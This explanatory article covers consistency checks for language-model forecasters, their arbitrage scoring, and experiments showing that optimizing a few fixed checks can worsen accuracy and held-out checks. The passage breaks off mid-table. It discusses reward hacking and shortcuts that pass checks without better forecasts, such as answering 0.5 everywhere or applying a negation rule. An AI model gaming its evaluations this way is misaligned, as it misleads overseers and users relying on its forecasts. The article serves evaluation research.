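# Goodhart's law in training language models against fixed consistency checks, and the problem of generating checks adversarially

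## What is a consistency check, and why train a model against one?

A consistency check tests whether a model's answers to logically related questions fit together. Researchers run these checks on language models when nobody can yet tell whether any single answer is right, usually in forecasting. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Will Trump be elected US president?" and 0.7 to "Will someone other than Trump be elected US president?" Exactly one of these will happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. This shows before the election that at least one of them is wrong, although the numbers alone don't show which.

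*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) opens with this pair of answers. The paper studies forecasters, which are systems that take a yes/no question about the future and return a probability. In its experiments, the forecaster is a prompted language model. Because a consistency score can be computed without knowing outcomes, a developer could use it to train a model on questions about 2028 without waiting for 2028. But a model trained against a short list of checks may learn only to pass those checks. That would be a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimizes for the measure.

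### How a check works

Formally, a check pairs a relation R on questions with a relation S on answers. Whenever the questions stand in relation R, the answers of the forecaster F must stand in relation S:

R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ))

For the Trump questions, R is "x₂ is the negation of x₁" and S is "the two forecasts add up to 1". In any consistency check, the actual outcomes, written as 1 for whatever happens and 0 for whatever does not, must always satisfy S, and so must any forecast from an accurate model of the world that is still uncertain about the result. A violation therefore proves there is an error somewhere.

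Paleka and colleagues used ten types of check. In the table, ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or", and Q∣P is the question of whether Q happens given that P does.

| Check | Questions | Condition on the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P, ¬P | F(P) + F(¬P) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P, Q, with the same meaning | F(P) = F(Q) |
| Consequence | P, Q, where P implies Q | F(Q) is at least as high as F(P) |
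| AndOr | P, Q, P∧Q, P∨Q | F(P∧Q) + F(P∨Q) = F(P) + F(Q) |
| And | P, Q, P∧Q | F(P∧Q) is at most the smaller of F(P) and F(Q), and at least F(P) + F(Q) − 1 |
| Or | P, Q, P∨Q | F(P∨Q) is at least the larger of F(P) and F(Q), and at most their sum |
| But | P, ¬P∧Q, P∨Q | F(P) + F(¬P∧Q) = F(P∨Q) |
| Cond | P, Q∣P, P∧Q | F(P∧Q) = F(P) · F(Q∣P) |
| CondCond | P, Q∣P, T∣(P∧Q), P∧Q∧T | F(P∧Q∧T) = F(P) · F(Q∣P) · F(T∣P∧Q) |
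| ExpEvidence | P, Q, P∣Q, P∣¬Q | F(P) = F(Q) · F(P∣Q) + (1 − F(Q)) · F(P∣¬Q) |

The Trump example is a Negation check, which requires the probabilities that something happens and that it does not happen to sum to 1. Paraphrase requires the same probability for two wordings of one question. Cond applies the rule for conditional probability. If a forecaster gives a party a 0.5 chance of winning the presidency, and a 0.6 chance of winning the popular vote if it wins the presidency, then it must give the party a 0.3 chance of winning both. Real forecasts rarely satisfy these equations exactly, so Paleka and colleagues also needed to measure how large each violation was. Their main measure, the arbitrage metric, is the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts.

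Each type is a template that has to be filled with questions. Paleka and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o do most of the writing. For one And check, it took a question about a US federal law on the ethical use of AI in energy management and another about a nationwide AI policy in Canada, and wrote a third asking whether both will happen before 2028. A model also scored how relevant the paired questions were to each other, to exclude combinations such as SpaceX's valuation conditional on Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Another model call then removed sets that lacked the intended logical structure. The forecaster receives each question separately.

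Paleka and colleagues also mention checks beyond these ten types, such as asking a forecaster which of two events is more likely and comparing its answer with the probabilities it gave for each.

### Grading models that humans cannot grade

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, had already proposed the approach for models whose decisions people cannot judge right or wrong. Software engineers have long used a similar method, metamorphic testing, in which they run a program several times on related inputs and check whether the outputs are related as they should be. Fluri and colleagues extended the method to tasks where determining the right answer is beyond human ability, not just difficult, and tried it on chess positions, forecasts and legal judgments.

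Of the systems Fluri and colleagues tested, only the chess engine Leela Chess Zero was already far beyond human level. It rates positions from −1 (loss) to 1 (win), and they compared its ratings of positions that should be worth the same. They took 400,000 positions from master games and checked the ratings before and after a forced move, the engine's own recommended move, or a swap of the two players' pieces. They also rotated and reflected 200,000 artificial positions without pawns, where the board's orientation doesn't matter. Ratings of the rotated and reflected boards differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases, but by more than 0.5 in only 0.09%. Swapping the players changed the rating by more than 0.05 in 0.4% of cases.

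Leela was consistent most of the time, but its rare failures could be very bad. In one game position, its recommended move cut its own estimate of Black's winning chances from 68% to 0%. Eight times as much search reduced recommended-move failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Fluri and colleagues also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which kept and recombined the positions that produced the largest inconsistencies. It found up to nine times as many severe failures as random search, though fewer mild ones. The algorithm searched for new positions on which the engine would fail a check the researchers had already written, not for new kinds of check.

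For forecasting, they tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, on 380 questions with 1,220 variants in all. They drew 279 questions from Autocast, a forecasting dataset, and created the rest, partly with GPT-4. The four checks were negation, paraphrasing, Bayes' rule (which ties the probability of A given B to that of B given A) and monotonicity. Monotonicity covers quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre record, which cannot get slower. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called it strong above 0.2.

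| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Rewording the question causes most of these failures, and randomness causes some, since a language model can return different numbers for the same question. When Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times word for word, instead of in four paraphrases, the rate of strong violations fell from about 30% to 6%. The newer model did far better on three of the checks but hardly better on Bayes' rule. This gave Fluri and colleagues cautious hope that more complex checks would keep exposing errors as models improve.

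The legal tests used two systems. One was a classifier, built on the small language model BERT, that predicts from the facts of a case whether the European Convention on Human Rights was violated. Rewording a random fact rarely changed its prediction. But rewording the fact the classifier weighted most heavily flipped the prediction in 50% of the cases where it had predicted no violation, and in 7% of the cases where it had predicted a violation.

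In the other legal test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided on bail for 1,560 suspects, each with ten altered versions whose criminal records were slightly better or worse. For 78 suspects (5%), a worse record led to a more lenient answer. Most of these cases involved a reply of "undecided", and only ten were flips between yes and no. Fluri and colleagues attribute the low rate to the small number of features in the bail data, which makes it easy for a model to apply a simple rule. A model can apply such a rule consistently and still make bad bail decisions.

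The percentages apply only to the 2023 models tested and the thresholds the researchers chose, but the method has a limitation that also applies to later models. A single violation shows that the model is wrong somewhere, whereas passing every check shows very little, because the model may be wrong on cases nobody checked. Fluri and colleagues wrote that passing such checks "should never be interpreted as a safety guarantee".

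### From measure to training target

The usual way to grade a forecaster is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, where an outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A forecaster that answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25, which Paleka and colleagues treat as the level of random guessing.

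The Brier score can't be computed without outcomes, and a question about 2040 doesn't have one yet. Old questions with known answers are a partial substitute. But Paleka et al. (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, argue that results on them are hard to trust because of temporal leakage, in which information from after a question's date reaches the model, and that a good test result may not carry over to real forecasting. Some new kinds of question also have no suitable past examples. Consistency checks avoid these problems and are easy to produce in bulk. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 sets of related questions from 900 synthetic questions resolving in 2028, and forecasts on these sets can be scored today.

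So far the checks only measure a finished model, without changing it. In training, a developer would instead adjust the model's weights to reduce the violations. Fluri and colleagues point to precedents in machine learning, where developers train a model to give the same output for altered copies of the same input, typically when correct labels are expensive. Paleka and colleagues raised the possibility of training a language model forecaster to minimize their violation scores, and said that this "may or may not" improve its forecasts.

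A fixed check set is a list of check types that the developer chooses before training and does not change in response to the model. A held-out check is a type that the developer measures but does not optimize against, in order to find out whether the model has become more consistent in general. Fluri and colleagues wrote that one can "only test and train against a finite number of consistency metrics", and not against the general notion of a consistent world model. They thought it would be excellent news if improvement on a few checks spread to the rest, but when they prompted models to be consistent about negation, the models' results on the other checks did not reliably improve.

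Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything passes Negation, Paraphrase and ExpEvidence. It also satisfies the formulas for Consequence, AndOr, And and Or, and fails only But, Cond and CondCond. A developer who left those three off the list could train a model towards a perfect consistency score and end up with one whose forecasts carry no information about the future. Paleka and colleagues expected a varied list to be much harder to satisfy without a consistent picture of the world. That is plausible, but it matters a lot whether it holds for a model under heavy training pressure.

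Goodhart's law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied the effect in systems that learn by maximizing a numerical reward. When the reward was an imperfect stand-in for the true objective, optimizing it beyond some critical point often lowered performance on the true objective, across a wide range of environments and reward functions. Training on the stand-in can therefore help at first, but even if it correlates well with the true objective before training, it may not continue to do so. Among the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, but nobody had trained those models to pass the checks.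 Paleka and colleagues also concede that part of the correlation comes from better models being better at both.

"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" raises this problem in a short passage on future work. Its ArbitrageForecaster, a wrapper that adjusts a model's forecasts to make them agree, had shown that a forecaster can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. The paper concludes that a learning model could have "Goodharted" consistency if it were used as a training metric. As a possible remedy, it proposes adversarial training, in which a second agent would "instantiate consistency checks that it believes the agent will perform poorly on".

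Paleka and colleagues suggested this agent but did not build it. The peer-reviewed version of the work, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), still lists it as future work. The proposal leaves unclear whether the agent would only pick tricky questions for the ten existing templates or would invent new types of check. Inventing new types is much harder, but it would be needed to test a model trained on all ten formulas.

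## How is inconsistency scored?

To score how badly a set of forecasts fails a check, Paleka and colleagues drew on an old argument about betting.

### Dutch books

We can treat each forecast as a price. A forecaster that gives an event probability q will buy or sell, for q dollars, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In the Trump example from the previous section, the two tickets cost 50 and 70 cents. A bettor sells both to the forecaster and collects $1.20. Exactly one ticket wins, so the bettor pays out $1 and keeps 20 cents, whoever becomes president. If the prices had added up to less than a dollar, the bettor would have bought both tickets instead.

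A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti later called probabilities "coherent" if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states his theorem for a finite list of events: the forecasts fit some single probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book against them exists.

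In one half of the proof, all the prices come from one distribution. Every bet then has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets, so no combination can make money in every outcome. For the other half, we can write each possible outcome as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per question. The coherent forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of those lists. An incoherent forecast lies outside this set, so some plane separates it from the set, and the plane's coefficients give the stakes for a Dutch book.

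Philosophers dispute whether this makes incoherence irrational. A person can refuse to bet, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone who is unsure whether a complicated statement is a logical truth may have good reason to give it a probability below 1, even though the axioms require exactly 1 for logical truths. The dispute matters less here because nobody bets against the language model, and the profit is only a unit of measurement.

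### A market whose prices move

The trouble with this unit is that it has no upper limit. A bettor who has found a Dutch book can double the profit by doubling every stake. For this reason, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses Dutch books only as a yes/no test. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.501 for an event and its negation would permit unlimited profit, as would forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9. But as Paleka and colleagues remark, nobody should throw away an election model because it puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on the next.

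Andrews and Sarkar keep the profit finite by capping the total stake. Paleka and colleagues instead let the prices move against the bettor. They use a logarithmic market maker, a device of the economist Robin Hanson, which stands ready to trade with anyone and shifts its price with each trade. A bettor who moves the price of a question from p₀ to p earns

- log p − log p₀ if the event happens,
- log(1 − p) − log(1 − p₀) if it does not.

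The logarithms are natural and the amounts are in dollars. Moving a price from 0.5 to 0.6 earns 18 cents if the event happens and loses 22 cents if it doesn't. As *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains, a bettor facing this rule maximizes her expected profit by moving the price to the probability she believes.

On a single question, then, every move that could win could also lose. Guaranteed profit becomes possible only when logic links several questions and a gain on one can cover a loss on another. The arbitrage metric is the largest such profit, which Paleka and colleagues find as follows:

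1. Take the forecasts F(x₁), …, F(xₙ) as opening prices.
2. Let the bettor choose new prices p₁, …, pₙ.
3. For each outcome that logic permits, add up the bettor's profit over all n questions. (For Negation there are two such outcomes, since exactly one of the two events must happen.)
4. Keep the smallest of these totals, which is what the bettor is sure of.
5. Choose the new prices that make this smallest total as large as possible.

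In symbols, with Ω as the set of permitted outcomes and gᵢ(ω) as the profit on question i in outcome ω,

V(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)) = max over p of [ min over ω in Ω of Σᵢ gᵢ(ω) ]

The procedure yields a violation score V and also a set of corrected prices, which satisfy the check.

### Working out the formulas

Suppose a forecaster gives 0.7 to a question and 0.4 to a paraphrase of it. The two must resolve the same way, so the bettor moves both prices to a common value p. Her total profit is

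- 2 log p − log(0.7 × 0.4) if the event happens,
- 2 log(1 − p) − log(0.3 × 0.6) if it does not.

Raising p increases the first amount and decreases the second. Both are positive for any p between about 0.529 and 0.576. The smaller of the two is largest where they are equal, at p ≈ 0.555, and there the bettor earns about 0.095 either way. In general,

p = √(F(P)F(Q)) / [√(F(P)F(Q)) + √((1 − F(P))(1 − F(Q)))]

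V = −2 log[√(F(P)F(Q)) + √((1 − F(P))(1 − F(Q)))]

The corrected price is the average of the two forecasts on the log-odds scale, log(p/(1 − p)), where the step from 0.98 to 0.99 is much longer than the step from 0.50 to 0.51. Their arithmetic mean would be 0.55.

Negation needs no new work. A forecast for ¬P implies a forecast of 1 − F(¬P) for P, and putting that in place of F(Q) gives

V = −2 log[√(F(P)(1 − F(¬P))) + √((1 − F(P))F(¬P))]

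For forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6, V is about 0.01, and Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing when V is at least 0.01. They illustrate this threshold with a forecaster that gives the Republican and Democratic candidates a total probability of 110%. They acknowledge that the threshold is a choice, and the theory doesn't single it out. Small errors score very low under the formula. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.51 have a tenth of the gap between 0.5 and 0.6 but score only about 0.0001, a hundredth as much. The Trump pair of 0.5 and 0.7 scores about 0.043.

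The arbitrage metric penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) should each sum to 1, and both are off by 0.1. A linear score of the kind Fluri and colleagues mostly used would give them the same score, but the arbitrage metric gives the second pair about 0.057, more than five times as much as the first. That seems right for many purposes, because a forecaster that gives a probability of 1% when its other answer implies 11% is off by a factor of eleven.

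Cond brings in a conditional question, which the market cancels if its condition fails. Three outcomes are possible: P and Q both happen, P happens without Q, or P fails and the bet on Q∣P earns nothing. The bettor sets prices p, q and pq and makes her profit equal in all three. The result is

V = −2 log[√(F(P)F(Q∣P)F(P∧Q)) + √((1 − F(P)F(Q∣P))(1 − F(P∧Q)))]

This is the Paraphrase formula again, comparing F(P)F(Q∣P) with F(P∧Q). In the earlier example of a party's chances, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 required 0.3 for winning both the presidency and the popular vote. If the forecaster gives 0.4 instead, the bettor raises the first two prices to 0.5345 and 0.6517 and lowers the third to their product, 0.3483. She makes about 0.011 whichever of the three outcomes occurs, so the forecasts narrowly fail the check.

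For the other checks, the algebra becomes unmanageable, so Paleka and colleagues use a numerical method. It moves all the prices gradually so that the bettor's profit rises at the same rate in every permitted outcome, and stops when no such movement is possible. Every check yields a profit in the same unit, so they can add scores across checks. The separate formulas of Fluri and colleagues offered no principled way to do this.

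Kroer, Dudík and colleagues (2016), in *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming*, prove the standard result that, for a wide class of market makers, the largest guaranteed profit equals a distance from the current prices to the nearest coherent ones. Under the logarithmic rule, that distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. So at least for checks without conditional questions, V measures how far the forecasts would have to move to become coherent.

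In one sense, moving them there must make them more accurate. De Finetti had a second definition of coherence, which *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) presents alongside the betting one: forecasts are coherent if no rival set has a better Brier score in every outcome. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended this to every proper scoring rule, meaning every rule under which a forecaster expects the best score by reporting its true belief. Under any such rule, for each incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens.

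The guarantee covers the total error over all the questions, though, not the error on each one. Replacing forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.55 and 0.55 lowers the summed squared error by 0.045 whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, the squared error on the question that had 0.7 rises from 0.09 to about 0.20, so a user who asked only that question gets a less accurate forecast. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) warn in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* that simply moving forecasts to the consistent set can reduce accuracy. The theorem doesn't rule this out when accuracy depends on only some of the questions.

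### Allowing for noise

Paleka and colleagues also built a second score, the frequentist metric, which treats inconsistency as a statistical question. Imagine a forecaster with a good simulator of the world. It runs the simulator n times and reports the fraction of runs in which an event occurs. Even if the simulator is perfect, its forecasts for P and ¬P will not add up to exactly 1 if it uses separate runs for each, because each forecast carries sampling noise with variance p(1 − p)/n. The metric compares the observed inconsistency with the amount such noise would produce. For Negation it is

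v = |F(P) + F(¬P) − 1| / √(F(P)(1 − F(P)) + F(¬P)(1 − F(¬P)) + 0.001)

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero when the forecasts are 0 or 1. A check fails when v exceeds 0.129. That number assumes 400 runs and a 99% confidence interval, and Paleka and colleagues picked it to agree roughly with the arbitrage threshold. The pair (0.5, 0.59) scores 0.128 and just passes.

This metric adds a reason for the tolerance. A failure on the arbitrage metric means that a bettor could make at least one cent, whereas a failure here means that the gap is too large to be explained by the noise of a 400-run simulation. The figure of 400 is still an assumption, because Paleka and colleagues did not estimate how noisy any particular language model is. A model that varies more than the imaginary simulator will fail for that reason alone.

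The 2024 models did badly on both scores. OpenAI's o1-mini, then among the best reasoning models, exceeded the arbitrage threshold on 58% of Negation pairs and 24% of And sets built from prediction-market questions. Later models seem to handle simple cases much better. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most of the models it tested on two scores, one for mutually exclusive outcomes and one for ordered outcomes, such as bitcoin ending the year above $200,000 or above $220,000. Those scores cover only outcomes listed under a single event.

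### Did the score track accuracy?

To find out whether consistent forecasters are also accurate, Paleka and colleagues needed questions that had already resolved. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, which resolved between May and August 2024, and 1,000 that a language model had written from news articles, which resolved in July and August. All the events fell after the models' training data ended. From these questions they built 500 sets of related questions for each of the ten checks and put them to 15 forecasters, though o1-preview got only 50 sets per check because of its cost.

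The 15 forecasters used a small set of models: versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 3.1, o1-mini and o1-preview. Several models appear twice, once answering with only a number and once reasoning first. Paleka and colleagues dropped any forecaster with a Brier score worse than 0.25, so that very inaccurate forecasters would not inflate the correlation, and then correlated the average violation with the average Brier score. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

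| Check | Arbitrage, market questions | Arbitrage, news questions | Frequentist, market questions | Frequentist, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| CondCond | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Consequence | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
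| ExpEvidence | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| AndOr | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| All checks | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Cond is the most successful check here. With forty correlations in the table, the highest could be partly due to luck, but Cond and CondCond stay near 0.7 or above in every column. Negation's correlation falls from 0.60 on market questions to −0.36 on news questions, where the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate. ExpEvidence's correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.77 on the same forecasts when only the scoring formula changes.

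The difference between checks may arise because forecasters keep their answers close to 0.5, which works well on Negation but not on Cond. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

These correlations are also imprecise. With 15 independent forecasters, a standard 95% interval would be about 0.16 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.62, and about −0.74 to 0.19 for the correlation of −0.36. The real uncertainty is larger, since fewer than 15 forecasters remained after the exclusions and many of them share an underlying model. Paleka and colleagues caution that their selection of forecasters is limited and may not represent future ones.

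Paleka and colleagues also correlated the same Brier scores with the models' error rates on college-level questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam unrelated to forecasting. This helps show how much of the correlation between consistency and accuracy comes from better models being better at both. The MMLU correlation was 0.55 on market questions and 0.38 on news questions, against 0.62 and 0.49 for the combined arbitrage score, so the arbitrage score predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did. The frequentist score did clearly better, at 0.85 and 0.66.

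Andrews and Sarkar have since found the same pattern in forecasts of stock returns. Across 15 models, their own measure of incoherence had a rank correlation of 0.91 with Brier scores, although those scores all lay between 0.197 and 0.216.

### From correlation to training

This evidence gives some support for using the violation score V to choose among existing models, but much less for training on it. The developers of these models had trained them for general ability, not to lower V. Among such models, a low V probably goes with accuracy because both come from a better grasp of the world and of what the questions mean. Training directly on V can lower it without improving that grasp.

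A programmer could satisfy the Negation check by adding a simple rule to a forecaster: when a question has the form "Will X not happen?", forecast X and subtract the answer from 1. The violation score would drop to zero on every pair the rule recognizes, while the forecasts for the original questions and their Brier scores would stay the same. No forecaster in the 2024 sample worked this way, so the sample provides no evidence about accuracy when one does. Training on Negation would reward this shortcut as much as real understanding, and the shortcut is surely easier to learn.

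Research on reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want, makes the same restriction explicit. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a stand-in for the true goal by its correlation with that goal under a "base policy", the behaviour before anyone optimized the stand-in. In its traffic example, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes as long as people drive in the usual way. But a policy optimized for the stand-in did worse on the true goal than ordinary human driving. For consistency scores, the base policy is the behaviour of the 2024 forecasters.

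A high correlation with the goal does not show that a score is safe to optimize, because many different scores can have the same correlation and diverge from the goal in different cases once a system optimizes them. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a system to do as well as possible under the worst of all the scores that share a given correlation with the goal.

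## What happened when a forecaster was optimized against a few fixed checks?

In a separate experiment, Paleka and colleagues tried to make one of the 2024 models more consistent. Their wrapper, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a language model extra questions related to the user's question, and adjusts the model's answer to fit its other answers better. It doesn't change the model's weights.

### How the wrapper works

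ArbitrageForecaster uses the corrected prices that the arbitrage metric yields along with the violation score. Given a question x and a check, it

1. generates the other questions that the check needs (for Negation, only ¬x),
2. asks the base model for a forecast on each question separately,
3. computes the corrected prices for the whole set,
4. returns the corrected price for x and discards the rest.

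Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.7 to a question and 0.5 to its negation. The second answer implies 0.5 for the original question, so the wrapper averages 0.7 and 0.5 on the log-odds scale and returns about 0.60.

ArbitrageForecaster can also apply several checks in a row, weighting the running forecast by the number of answers that went into it. After a Negation step, for example, the running forecast combines two of the model's answers. A Paraphrase step then gives it twice the weight of the one new answer, so that all three answers count equally. With equal weights, the new answer would count as much as the first two together.

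The wrapper's forecasts often fail the check even though the corrected prices satisfy it, because the wrapper corrects each question as part of a different set. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a paraphrase of it, and 0.7 to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. For the original question, the wrapper combines 0.5 with 0.6 and returns about 0.55. For the first paraphrase, it combines 0.6 with 0.7 and returns about 0.65, so the two forecasts still differ by about 0.1.

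This should affect Negation less, because negating a question twice usually gives something close to the original. If it gave exactly the original, and the model always gave the same answer to the same question, one pass would make the probabilities in every Negation pair add up to 1. In the peer-reviewed version, Paleka and colleagues predict that the method will do best on Negation and Paraphrase, which need only one starting question.

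### Repeating the correction

To address leftover inconsistency, ArbitrageForecaster at depth 2 treats its depth-1 version as the base model. In the paraphrase example, it would average 0.55 and 0.65 and return about 0.60 for the original question. Depth 3 uses the depth-2 version as its base model, and so on.

Paleka and colleagues prove that this works under certain assumptions. Their theorem covers a single check, with a fixed procedure that always generates the same related questions for a given x. If the forecast for every question converges to a limit strictly between 0 and 1 as the depth grows, the violation score tends to zero. For Paraphrase, each round averages a question's forecast with its paraphrase's forecast. Once the forecasts have converged, another round leaves them unchanged, which can only happen if the two were already equal.

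They call this "a somewhat weak result". Only Negation and Paraphrase have a fixed procedure. The other checks use additional questions, which the software samples, so a test will normally use different questions from the wrapper. They say that giving the wrapper the test's questions would be cheating.

The theorem also leaves open when the forecasts settle. A second theorem answers this for Paraphrase alone. Write paraⁱ(x) for the question after i rounds of paraphrasing. At depth r, the wrapper's forecast Fʳ(x) satisfies

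log-odds Fʳ(x) = (1/2ʳ) · Σᵢ C(r, i) · log-odds F(paraⁱ(x)), with i running from 0 to r,

where C(r, i) is the binomial coefficient. At depth 4, the wrapper averages five answers with weights of 1, 4, 6, 4 and 1 sixteenths. If the model's answers along the chain of paraphrases converge in log-odds, so do these averages. Whether a real model's answers converge is an empirical matter. And both theorems concern only the check that the wrapper applies. They guarantee nothing about other checks or about accuracy.

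Greater depth is also expensive. One pass through all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question, 21 to make forecasts and 28 to generate the related questions. Depth r takes 49ʳ calls, or about 5.8 million at depth 4. For GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, Paleka and colleagues estimated a cost per question of 2 cents at depth 1 and $2,500 at depth 4. Some checks also can't sensibly be nested. Wrapping Cond in itself would produce questions of the form "P given (Q given R)", which have no meaning in probability theory.

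### Four runs on one model

For these reasons they tested only four configurations, all with GPT-4o-mini as the base model. Three nested the wrapper up to depth 4, one on Negation, one on Paraphrase, and one on both. The fourth applied ExpEvidence up to four times in a row, without nesting, and drew a new related question Q each time. The table shows the results on questions written from news articles. Each entry outside the last row is an average violation under the arbitrage metric, and lower is better in every row.

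| Check | Base model | Negation, 4 rounds | Paraphrase, 4 rounds | Both, 4 rounds | ExpEvidence, 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Consequence | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| AndOr | 0.017 | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.011 |
| And | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Or | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
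| But | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.048 | 0.083 | 0.035 |
| Cond | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| CondCond | 0.084 | 0.136 | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.044 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

The Negation run is the clearest case of a check improving while most of what a developer cares about got worse. The share of Negation pairs that failed fell from 43% to 9%. Four of the nine held-out checks also improved, but the other five got worse by much larger amounts. The violation on Cond, the check that had tracked accuracy best among the 2024 models, grew in every round, from 0.062 to 0.131. The share of And sets that failed rose from 20% to 65%.

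Accuracy also fell. The Brier score rose to 0.204 in the first round and then stayed near 0.20. By the fourth round, the wrapper's advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.25, was about a quarter smaller than the base model's.

Optimizing Negation and Paraphrase together nearly eliminated both kinds of violation. Paleka and colleagues were encouraged that optimizing for the second check had not undone the improvement on the first, and "cautiously optimistic" that the same might hold for the full list. But the Brier score rose in each round, to 0.188, 0.195, 0.200 and 0.202. After two rounds the forecasts were already clearly less accurate, yet the average over all ten checks was 0.029, slightly better than the base model's 0.030.

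The other two runs went well. Four rounds on Paraphrase improved the Brier score to 0.175 and reduced violations on every check except Cond. The Paraphrase wrapper averages the model's answers to several wordings of one question, which probably removes some random error.

The ExpEvidence run improved least on its own check, where the failure rate fell only from 27% to 20%. Yet it lowered the average violation on all ten checks and had the best Brier score of the four after the last round. Paleka and colleagues had hoped for this kind of result, because the ExpEvidence formula makes the forecast for P take account of another question Q and of how P depends on it. They still concluded that the run gave no clear evidence of broad improvement. They also wanted a comparison with a model that considers the same related questions in its reasoning before answering. Without that comparison, it isn't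 clear whether the improvement came from the probability rule or from the extra questions.

Averages that include the optimized checks make the runs look better than they were. The average violation on the other checks changed as follows.

| Run | Held-out checks, before | Held-out checks, after | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.029 | 0.051 | +0.016 |
| Both | 0.031 | 0.039 | +0.017 |
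| Paraphrase | 0.032 | 0.028 | −0.010 |
| ExpEvidence | 0.031 | 0.018 | −0.012 |

The optimized checks improved in all four runs, so they could not be used to tell which runs helped accuracy and which hurt it. The held-out checks moved in the same direction as the Brier score each time. Four runs on one model are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer should keep some checks out of the optimization and monitor them.

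The results are mixed. Paleka and colleagues say in their introduction that the gains do not generalize to held-out checks or improve forecasting, but in their results section they say only that they "do not observe reliable improvements" in either. The tables support the second, weaker claim. Two of the four runs improved accuracy and most of the held-out checks, but nobody could have known beforehand which two would. The tables give no margins of error, which matters for Brier score differences of about 0.01, though they report very similar results on the prediction-market questions.

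### How repairing one check can break another

An invented example shows how a correction on Negation can make forecasts less consistent on Cond. Suppose a model forecasts 0.4 for P, 0.5 for Q given P, and 0.2 for P∧Q. These forecasts satisfy Cond exactly, because 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Suppose the model also has no settled way of handling negated questions and answers 0.5 to each.

| Question | Forecast | Forecast for its negation | Forecast after one Negation round |
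|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.449 |
| Q∣P | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
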